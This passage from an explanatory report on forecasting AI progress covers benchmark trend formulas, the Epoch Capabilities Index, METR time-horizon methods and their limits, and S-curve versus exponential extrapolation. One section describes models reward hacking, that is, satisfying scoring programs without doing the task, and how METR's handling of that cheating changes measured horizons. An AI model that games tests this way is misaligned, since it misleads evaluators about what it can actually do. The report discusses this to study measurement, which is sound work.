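where n counts the improvements so far and α differs between benchmarks. The fitted β is about −0.57, which makes the tenth improvement typically about a quarter as large as the first.

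The formula was tested by leaving out the last improvement on each of 254 benchmarks and predicting it. The error was 16.9%, compared with 24.0% for predicting no change. Predicting no change is a weak baseline because every case in the test was an improvement, so it was always wrong. The formula also predicts only how large the next record will be, so a forecast for a given date requires a separate prediction of the timing.

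Benchmark gains vary so much around the trend that about one in 50 should be ten times the recent size. Anyone who follows dozens of benchmarks should expect to see such a jump occasionally, so a single one doesn't show that the overall trend has changed.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

A single benchmark covers only a narrow range of difficulty, so a trend over several years has to join many of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does this with one formula:

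score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) is the logistic curve again. C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it.

The method relies on different models having taken some of the same tests. Suppose an old model and a new one have no benchmark in common, but a third model has taken the tests of both. The third model's scores show how much harder the new tests are, so researchers can compare the other two. The researchers had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, fewer than a fifth of all possible pairs, and chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fitted them. Only differences between models and benchmarks affect the predicted scores, so they used WinoGrande, a common-sense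 test, to fix the zero point and the unit. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, which correspond to scores of 83% and 93% on WinoGrande.

The fit uses no release dates, yet the capability of the best models rises in roughly a straight line over time. The slope is 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), so a year's progress is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The projection of 4.4 for October 2028 adds three more gaps of that size. Uncertainty in the slope alone gives a range of about 4.1 to 4.8.

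A forecast from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. The researchers chose that date as the worst case because reasoning models were just arriving.

To look for an acceleration, they fit two straight lines that meet at a date estimated from the data, then compare the slopes. They count it as an acceleration if the second slope is at least twice the first. In simulations where the speed of progress suddenly doubled, they could usually detect the change within two or three months. But in simulations with no change, the test still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

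On the real data, the breakpoint falls in April 2024. The slope rises from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, a ratio of 1.95, which just misses the threshold. With so many false alarms, this would be weak evidence by itself. But Epoch AI also finds a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon, a separate measure, from October 2024, which makes a real change more likely. The forecast depends on which slope is extended. Extending the later one would put the best models at about 4.8 in October 2028.

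### The Epoch Capabilities Index through 2026

Epoch AI applies the same method to new results as they come in and publishes the resulting ratings as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index requires at least four benchmark scores for each model. Globaia, a site that charts the index, explains that the scale is arbitrary, with Epoch AI setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

| Model | Release | ECI |
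|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

The first three values come from Epoch AI's page on the ECI trend, and the GPT-6 Astra value comes from Epoch AI's September 2026 page on that model.

These figures can be used to check the Rosetta Stone slope of 0.55 units a year. On the original scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.68 to 0.84 units apart, depending on which of two versions of Sonnet one uses. The same gap is 20 points on the ECI, so the slope is equivalent to about 13 to 16 ECI points a year. At that rate, the best model thirteen months after GPT-5 should have had an ECI of about 164 to 168. GPT-6 Astra had 167, so capability followed the trend, at least for the first year of the three-year forecast.

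Reasoning models steepened the trend. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A forecaster who extended the trend for models without reasoning would have expected less than half the progress that followed.

Like a forecast of loss, even an accurate forecast of the ECI wouldn't show which tasks a model could do. The method gives each model a single capability score, but Claude models do better on SWE-bench Verified than their score predicts, and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images.

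### Revised tests and missing data

Benchmarks can change partway through a trend. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very difficult mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% when it launched in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The corrected version has 43 problems, down from 50. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a score of 98% for the new model, which leaves later models almost no room to improve.

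A line from 5% to 98% joins scores on two different sets of problems. The rise is much too large for the revision to explain, so models clearly improved. But the revision partly determines the line's exact slope, and if the rise had been smaller, the revision alone could have explained it.

Composite indexes have the same problem. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, listed GPT-6 Astra at 53 on its Intelligence Index when it introduced version 4.3 on 7 September 2026. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* later listed the model at 57. A forecaster who recorded the leading score each month could mistake such a difference for progress, even though both scores are for a model OpenAI had already released. Epoch AI also refits the whole ECI when it adds models and benchmarks, which can shift earlier scores by a few points. It's safer to take every score in a trend from the same edition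 of an index.

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined whether public data up to 12 August 2026 can support forecasts of leading AI systems. Of the 62 systems in his sample, 43 have a figure for training compute and 26 have a METR time horizon, but only seven have both. Most of the closed models, including all those from 2026, have no compute figure, and none of the open-weight models has a time horizon. Anyone who fits a curve from compute to time horizon therefore has only seven systems to use, and these may not resemble the rest.

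Costa also compared old and new versions of tests. For seven systems that METR had measured on two versions of its task set, a doubling of the time horizon on the old version corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. A trend that switched from the old version to the new one would therefore appear to speed up even if the models were improving no faster. With only seven systems, the data are consistent with an increase of anywhere from about 2.0-fold to 2.6-fold.

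The choice of scale can also affect the result of a comparison. Costa compared six systems' scores on MMLU and a harder successor, MMLU-Pro. A given gain on MMLU came with about the same gain on MMLU-Pro on the logit scale, but with a gain about 1.3 times as large in percentage points. Both descriptions fit the same scores but would lead to different forecasts.

Of the 71 quantitative measurements in Costa's record, 52 came from METR's time-horizon work. These measurements share METR's tasks and methods and can therefore share its errors, so they are not 52 independent confirmations of a trend. The audit is a single-author preprint and Costa selected the sample, so the percentages may not hold for AI evaluation as a whole. The shortage of compute figures most affects forecasts that start from compute, and doesn't affect those that start from release dates.

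### A new benchmark with scores near zero

Scores are hardest to forecast on a benchmark that models can barely attempt. The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It places a model in unfamiliar, game-like environments, all of which people can solve. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the best of the leading models scored about 0.5% at release. The foundation later reported scores of 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September.

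In March, a forecaster had one point near the bottom of the curve and no slope to extend. The best score would have reached 3.6% after twelve months if it gained 2 a year on the logit scale, or about 67% after six months if it gained 12 a year. The March scores gave no reason to prefer either rate.

The Rosetta Stone method doesn't solve this problem. When every model scores close to zero, the fit can't distinguish a benchmark that is slightly too hard from one that is much too hard. The researchers suspect this makes their method overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks.

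A second score was available by July. A straight line through the March and July scores on the logit scale, extended to early September, gives a score in the low or mid 60s, close to the actual 62.7%. Two points are far too few to rely on, so the close match may be luck. The rise is also weak evidence about the overall pace of progress, because the ECI stayed on its existing trend over the same period.

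GPT-6 Astra's score depended heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. On the same day, the model scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% on one with context-management features that OpenAI had designed. The foundation treats the lower score as the like-for-like figure, while OpenAI cites the higher one. Switching harness raised the score by 6.4 on the logit scale, more than the 5.8 rise from March to September on the standard harness. A forecaster who compared March's 0.5% with September's 99.9% would have estimated a slope about twice as steep as one based on the standard harness alone.

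## Forecasting from the length of tasks AI can complete

METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Unlike a test score, it has no maximum, so forecasters can plot it on a logarithmic scale and extend the line without having to guess a ceiling. But to measure it, METR needs tasks that the best models fail, and by 2026 it was running out of them.

### How METR measures a time horizon

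*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. METR first pays skilled people to attempt each task and times them. These people have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions as the AI, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person succeeds in 1 hour and another in 4, the task counts as 2 hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task.

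Models then attempt the same tasks, using software that lets them run programs and edit files. METR runs each model six times on each task, and a program scores the results. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve relating the probability of success to the logarithm of the task's length:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. Take an invented model with a horizon of 60 minutes and β = 0.6:

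| Length of task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 77% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 60 minutes | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
| 4 hours | 23% |

The last step is to fit a straight line to the horizons of the leading models:

log₂ h = c + d/T

where d is a model's release date in days, c is a constant, and T is the doubling time. A forecaster extends this line.

A model with a two-hour horizon can have a much better than even chance on some two-hour tasks and a much worse one on others. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

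### The March 2025 paper and Time Horizon 1.1

Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks. The shortest 66 take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Another 97 take from a minute to about 30 hours, and seven are machine-learning research problems that take about eight hours. People spent 2,529 hours on over 800 attempts. Of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks, 286 succeeded.

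The 13 models tested came out between 2019 and 2025. The best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and horizons had doubled about every seven months. Kwa and colleagues extended this trend and projected that models would reach a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, between late 2028 and early 2031.

A forecast of this kind is less sensitive to errors in the horizon itself than to errors in the doubling time. If every horizon were ten times too long, the date would move by only log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 doublings, or just under two years.

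The paper also tested whether the trend depended on its choice of tasks. Leaving out the shortest tasks gave a growth rate for 2023 to 2025 within 11% of the rate for the whole period. Models did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those with limited resources or a changing environment, but improved at a similar rate on them. The doubling time was shorter on SWE-bench Verified, perhaps because the time estimates for its easier problems were too low.

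*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) uses a larger set of tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. METR also changed or removed tasks that were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to exploit, switched to different testing software, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. GPT-5's horizon rose from 137 to 214 minutes, while Claude Opus 4.5's rose only from 289 to 320. Some of the apparent speedup since the first paper may therefore come from the new tasks, as Costa's comparison of the two versions suggests.

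### How the fitting window changes the forecast

METR gives three doubling times for the new series, depending on where the fit begins. Suppose a forecaster starts from 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November 2025, and projects the best horizon on 31 December 2026, 402 days later:

| Models included in the fit | Doubling time | Doublings in 402 days | Projected horizon |
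|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 2.0 | 22 hours |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 3.1 | 45 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 4.5 | 124 hours |

The choice of window alone changes the forecast more than fivefold, even only 13 months ahead. A long window contains more models, but many are small by current standards and were built before developers trained models to reason at length. A short window reflects current methods better, but it rests on fewer models and gives more influence to the newest ones, whose horizons METR can measure least well.

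The starting value matters less. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its use of regularisation, a penalty that discourages steep curves. For a model that solves most of the tasks, a curve that is too flat crosses 50% at too long a task length. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A full 20% cut would reduce the three projections to about 18, 36 and 99 hours, delaying them by one to two months.

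Capability indexes provide some evidence about which window to use. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, describes a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, the length of task a model completes four times in five. The index has been rising by 14 points a year, which implies one doubling every 130 days. METR finds that 50% and 80% horizons follow very similar trends, so this rate supports the middle window. The check is only partial because the two measures cover many of the same models, but it makes 45 hours the most reasonable central estimate of the three. The interval around it should still be wide.

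*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* instead estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, doubling every 110 days, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. It also predicts that the pace will fall back in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of developers' computing budgets and can no longer grow so much faster than the rest of the budget.

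### How reliable the slope is

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much the doubling time depends on METR's statistical choices. METR treats each task's length as exactly known, although it often comes from one or two attempts. The analysis let these lengths vary and also took failed attempts into account. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

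The horizons changed much more. Counting failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, because a failure suggests a task takes longer than the successful attempts alone indicate. If METR's timings were all off by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. That would move the date of any milestone by about five months at the middle doubling time.

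ErnestScribbler couldn't test for one possible bias, which is that METR may have given its hardest tasks to its most skilled people. If it did, those tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones. METR's horizons for recent models would then be too low, and its estimated doubling time would be too long.

The difficulty of a task for AI also doesn't rise evenly with the time it takes a person. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a straight-line relationship, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Increasing the length of tasks AI can complete from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A constant doubling time could therefore hide a change in how fast models are improving.

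This doesn't seem to explain the recent speedup. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The horizon doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and o1, even though that step crosses most of the easy stretch, and about every three and a half months between o1 and Opus 4.6. Even if the horizon of Opus 4.6 was at the bottom of METR's interval, the doubling time since o1 would be less than five months.

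### The longest horizons METR has measured

METR's intervals have become very wide as models have approached the limits of its tasks:

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, on the original tasks | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 20.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

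METR can estimate a horizon well only if it has many tasks both shorter and longer than it. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. According to Planned Obsolescence, the dataset had 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Results like these show that the model is better than its predecessors, but they put hardly any upper limit on its ability. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), published that winter, described the expanded task set as already "nearly saturated", and since May METR's website has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

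We therefore can't tell from these results which window is right. When Opus 4.6 came out in early February, the three lines from Opus 4.5 had reached about 7, 8 and 9 hours. Its estimate of 12 hours is above all three, but all three are well inside its interval. Lee quotes METR's David Rein as writing, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." By the end of March, the slowest line, which has a doubling time of 196.5 days, had reached 8.4 hours, just below the interval for Mythos Preview. That is some evidence against that doubling time, but it doesn't help to choose between the two shorter ones.

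*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR released in November 2026, evaluates abilities that matter for AI research. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to an MIT Technology Review account relayed in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker where the work called for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Extending the trend in programming time horizons therefore does not forecast these abilities, which may be improving at a different rate or from a much lower starting point.

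### What the horizon doesn't measure

Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, set out its limits in a January 2026 note for METR. The time horizon measures difficulty, stated as the amount of human labour that a model can replace half the time. People often mistake it for how long an AI can work on its own, but models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would.

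A model that succeeds only half the time is also too unreliable for much real work. In the first paper, 80% horizons were about five times shorter than 50% horizons. In the formula, the two horizons are ln 4 / β doublings apart, so a fivefold gap implies a β of about 0.6. With that value, a model with a 50% horizon of 320 minutes would have an 80% horizon of about 65 minutes and a 99% horizon of less than two minutes.

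The last of these figures, the 99% horizon, is unreliable. Kwa estimates that to measure it, METR would need about 300 very different tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero. The 80% horizon is also unreliable, though less so, because it comes from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon. If a model improves on tasks it rarely completes, the curve can flatten and its 80% horizon can fall.

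Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. METR found that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Even within software, length doesn't always predict success. SWE-Lancer is a set of paid freelance programming jobs. A job's price should roughly track the hours it takes, but OpenAI found no correlation between price and whether models could do the job, and Kwa doesn't know why.

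The human times come from people new to the project. In a small test on METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained it. A task that takes a contractor eight hours might take a maintainer between half an hour and an hour and a half. An employer who reads an eight-hour horizon as a day of an experienced employee's work will therefore expect far too much from the AI.

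Results also depend on how METR scores cheating. Some models find ways to satisfy the scoring program without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches for such runs automatically and by hand, and human reviewers decide whether to change the score. Suppose a model passes 60% of eight-hour tasks but cheats on one in six of those passes. With β = 0.6, its horizon would be about 13 hours if METR accepted every pass, and 8 hours if it counted cheating as failure. That difference is larger than a typical gap between successive models. If newer models cheat more often, the scoring rule could also affect the slope.

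Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks that because of these problems the measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of its peers, and that its tasks are unrealistic because a program can score all of them, none involves working with or against anyone else, and few penalize mistakes. The objection to the sample matters less for a forecast than for an estimate of any single horizon, because a group that is uniformly too fast or too slow shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope. The objection to the tasks is harder to answer, because AI companies train models on tasks that a program can score, so models may improve faster on METR's tasks than on ordinary work.

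### Success rates on real research work

AI companies have begun to publish figures that help to test this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often its agents complete real research tasks on their own:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

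Naam calculates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes from OpenAI's data, after allowing for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes from similar data published by Google. The horizons he gets by extending METR's series with the capability index are 33 and 41 times as long. Some of the gap probably comes from whose working time is used to measure the tasks, since OpenAI's researchers already know their own projects while METR's contractors start without that knowledge. But even the largest difference in METR's small test, 18-fold, would not explain the whole gap.

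Naam also argues that the real-world horizon is growing much more slowly than METR's, but this depends on the success rate he uses. A logistic curve through OpenAI's two figures for each month, with each range placed at its geometric midpoint, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, which is close to METR's trend. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are rough because each curve is fitted to only two points, and the 80% estimates are especially rough because 80% lies well outside the data. They suggest that agents are improving quickly on tasks they used to fail, but are only slowly becoming reliable on short ones. Someone forecasting how much work a company can hand over without checking should therefore not assume that the 80% horizon will grow as fast as the 50% one.

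### Comparing models with people

METR's 50% standard stays the same at every length, but people also fail more often on longer tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes asking instead up to what length a model is more reliable than the people METR timed. On the logit scale, both success curves are straight lines:

logit p = a − b · log₂ t

The model's line starts higher but falls more steeply, so the two cross where

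log₂ t = (a_model − a_human) / (b_model − b_human)

GPT-5 matches people on tasks of about 4.5 hours, although its 50% horizon was 2.3 hours at the time. The task length at which models match people has doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's measure over the same period. If both trends continued exponentially, models would match people on month-long tasks in December 2026, whereas METR's measure wouldn't reach one month until November 2030.

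Comparing models with people makes sense, since a 50% success rate has no special connection to what people can do. But the crossing point is a poor quantity to extrapolate because it goes to infinity as the model's slope approaches the human slope, so a small error in either slope has a huge effect. The proposal's curve allows for this and gives September 2026 as the date when models would overtake people at every task length. If people could complete 80% of 16-hour tasks, instead of the 22% in METR's data, the date would move to April 2027. Extending the trend in the models' slopes directly gives about 2029, but that trend is so noisy that this date is also very uncertain.

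The human data are also weak. METR has said that the people it timed had too little incentive to finish long tasks, so their failures partly reflect how soon they gave up. The curve fitted to their results implies that they would complete about 3% of month-long tasks. That rate is too low to describe skilled employees, because employers wouldn't assign month-long projects if so few succeeded. A model that beats these people at every task length might therefore still be much less reliable than an ordinary employee.

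### Whether long projects are really long tasks

Extending the line far enough produces horizons of months or years, but it isn't clear what these would mean. METR's tasks are all self-contained, while projects that take months normally involve working with other people. Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or someone who works entirely alone. METR had no tasks that would distinguish the two.

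Ajeya Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence, argues that the measure may break down sooner, at a few weeks of work. Several people can't usefully share a one-hour job such as finding a bug, because each step depends on the one before. An eight-hour job is a little easier to divide, a month-long job divides well, and people nearly always split a job between teams if it needs years of work. If most long software projects are collections of shorter tasks, an AI that can reliably do the shorter tasks might be able to do projects of any size, with some copies planning the work and others carrying it out. The horizon would then rise sharply instead of steadily.

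Whether this works depends on how easily the AI can check each part. Suppose a month-long project splits into 20 tasks of eight hours, and a model has a 50% chance on each. Its chance of getting all 20 right at the first attempt is about one in a million. But if it can tell which attempts failed and try again, with the same chance each time, it will need about 40 attempts in total, on average. Retrying wouldn't help with tasks the model always fails, though, and GPT-5 failed about a third of the tasks near its horizon every time it tried them. A model would therefore need a horizon well above eight hours to finish such a project by retrying. Cotra's own example is a model that can consistently do 80-hour tasks.

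Cotra doubts that splitting projects up will fully work. People on a large project rely on an unwritten shared understanding, and dividing a six-month project into pieces that people can do without it might take two months. But AI agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than human teams do, so she thinks splitting could work for a surprisingly large class of software projects.

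One of Cotra's colleagues at METR has suggested measuring a task's difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, instead of the time one person would need. For tasks up to about 20 hours, the two have been nearly the same, but for longer projects they could differ widely. A project that takes one person a year might take a team a month. If team time is the better measure of difficulty, METR's horizon, which is measured in one person's hours, could start to rise faster than exponentially even while the underlying ability improves at a steady rate. A forecaster who extends the existing trend would then predict too short a horizon, and one who extends the new, steeper trend could mistake an effect of the measure for faster progress in AI.

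## How long a trend can be expected to hold

Anyone who extends METR's time horizon to month-long tasks assumes that a trend with about seven years of data will last several more years. AI's history is too short to show how safe that assumption is, but other technologies have much longer records.

### The record of other technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected 10 to 39 years of annual cost and production data for each of 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium and beer. They backtested six formulas by fitting each to the data up to a given year and predicting later costs.

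Two of the formulas matter most for AI. In the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by the same percentage every year, whatever the industry does. In Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, cost falls by the same percentage every time total production to date doubles. Wright's law gave the best predictions, but Moore's law was almost as accurate.

They perform alike because production usually grows exponentially too. Suppose cost is proportional to Q^(−w), where Q is total production, and Q grows as e^(gt). Then

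cost ∝ e^(−wgt)

which is Moore's law with an annual rate of wg. The two laws part only when production growth changes. If g halves, costs fall half as fast under Wright's law and just as fast as before under Moore's. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and in the vast majority of cases the two laws missed in the same direction by a similar amount.

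AI forecasters also can't easily tell from past results whether progress depends on time or on compute, because training compute has grown steadily over time. This uncertainty hardly matters while compute grows at its usual rate, but it will matter a great deal if that growth slows.

One of the six formulas used both time and production. It fitted past costs well but predicted later ones badly, which is a typical sign of overfitting. A formula with more constants to adjust can match accidents in the old data that don't recur. The choice among the other five made little difference. Forecast accuracy varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

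### How the error grows with distance

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong such forecasts should be. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of cost, μ is the average yearly change, and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. The shocks accumulate, so a bad year raises the whole future path. A forecaster should therefore start from the latest value, not from a line through all the old ones, and add the average change over the last m years for each year ahead. For a forecast τ years ahead, the expected squared error, in units of K², is

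(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the brackets comes from future shocks, and τ²/m comes from having estimated the slope on a limited record. The two are equal when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the record reaches back. The first factor allows for K itself being an estimate. Taking the square root gives the typical error in units of K:

| Years ahead | 7-year record | 33-year record |
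|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 10.8 | 5.9 |

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on only five yearly changes. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size. Good and bad years tend to come in runs, so the shocks cancel out less than independent ones would. After Farmer and Lafond added a correction for this, the predicted errors matched the actual ones, but they had chosen the size of the correction to produce that match.

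Their forecast for solar panels starts from a 2013 price of $0.82 per watt of capacity, with μ = −0.10 and K = 0.15 estimated from 33 yearly changes. For 2030, 17 years ahead, the expected change in the logarithm of the price is −1.7. Multiplying $0.82 by e^(−1.7) gives a median of 15 cents. The basic formula gives a typical error of 0.79 in the logarithm, and correcting for runs of good and bad years raises it to about 1.03. The 80% interval is then 4 to 56 cents. Theforecast gives about a 5% chance that the price will be no lower in 2030 than in 2013, since that would require an error 1.65 times the typical size.

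This is a good record for a method that uses no knowledge of the technologies themselves, but the test somewhat favoured the method. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had shown no significant improvement over their full records. A forecaster can't make this selection in advance, because a technology that is improving today may end up showing no significant improvement over its full record.

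AI also lies outside the range they tested. The fastest technology in the sample, DNA sequencing, became about 2.3 times cheaper in a typical year, while METR's time horizon grew about 3.3-fold a year even at its older, slower pace. Technologies that improved faster generally strayed further from their trends. Extending that pattern to the time horizon gives a K of about 0.9, so a forecast two years ahead from a seven-year record would typically miss by a factor of six. The horizon has been steadier than that so far, although seven years is a short time in which to be sure of it. According to *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, METR's straight line accounted for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon.

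### Why an S-curve's bend is hard to see coming

Every exponential trend must eventually flatten, and the resulting S-curve has a simple form:

h(t) = L / (1 + 2^(−(t − t₀)/T))

L is the ceiling, t₀ is the date of the bend, when growth is fastest and the curve has reached half its ceiling, and T is the early doubling time. Long before the bend, this is almost exactly

h(t) ≈ L · 2^((t − t₀)/T)

Doubling the ceiling and moving the bend one doubling time later leaves the second formula unchanged. Early data can therefore fix T very accurately and still say nothing about where the curve will flatten. Even close to the bend, the curve is hard to tell from an exponential:

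| Position on the curve | Value compared with an unbroken exponential |
|---|---|
| Three doubling times before the bend | 89% |
| One before | 67% |
| At the bend | 50% |
| One after | 33% |
| Three after | 11% |

METR's interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range is too wide to show whether the horizon is half what the trend predicts, so growth could slow without anyone being able to tell from the latest model.

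In February 2026, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* fitted a single S-curve to METR's time horizons for leading models and put the bend at 6 June 2025, eight months earlier. Kwa and colleagues had also tried an S-curve and found a bend far in the future. The difference probably comes partly from how each fit counted errors. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so every model counts about equally. The February paper minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, so the newest models, which have the longest horizons, count most. A curve that gives GPT-2 a horizon of three minutes instead of a few seconds is wrong by a factor of dozens, but this adds almost nothing to the total squared error.

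The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. The paper acknowledges that this comparison isn't fair, since METR's line was not meant to minimise that error. The paper's stated aim was to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, and it says such growth might continue.

Results from new models have since contradicted the single S-curve. GPT-5 came out two months after the supposed bend, and its horizon on METR's newer tasks was 214 minutes. An S-curve that passed close to GPT-5's result after bending would level off at 7 hours or less, but the low end of METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview is 8.5 hours.

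The paper's other model, which uses separate S-curves for base abilities and reasoning, is harder to rule out. Its reasoning curve bends on 6 June 2026, but its forecasts roughly match METR's exponential until July of that year, so earlier results could not distinguish the two. GPT-6 Astra's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index that September was still on trend, which is evidence against a sudden plateau. METR can't measure the newest AI models' time horizons well enough to show which forecast is right.

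The same paper proves that the product of several S-curves, each bending later than the last, can keep growing roughly exponentially until the final one bends. *The real cost of sequencing* describes progress in computer chips as a stack of S-curves from successive innovations. Airspeed records also rose through several generations of engine, from propellers to jets, but they stopped at about 3,500 km/h when nobody had enough reason to pay for the next one. The blogger Scott Alexander gives this example in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* and collects cases of people expecting a bend too early. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates were about to level off, and official forecasters did the same with the growth of solar power.

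### The case for faster-than-exponential growth

The trend could also bend upwards. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four shapes to METR's results from the newer task set and found that all four matched about equally well. These are the average dates at which each shape reaches two milestones:

| Shape | One month of work | 125 years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling time | September 2028 | July 2032 |
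| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

The power law allowed for growth slower than exponential, but the data favoured growth faster than exponential. The analysis also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date. The estimate of that date barely moved from the one assumed at the outset, so the data contained almost no information about when it would be.

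People who expect faster-than-exponential growth mostly argue from what long tasks require. One argument is that people can carry out projects of any length because they have a few general skills, such as planning and noticing their own mistakes, so an AI that acquired these skills would find further doublings of its time horizon easier. Going from one second to one day multiplies the horizon by about as much as going from one year to 100,000 years, but the first increase may require far more new skills.

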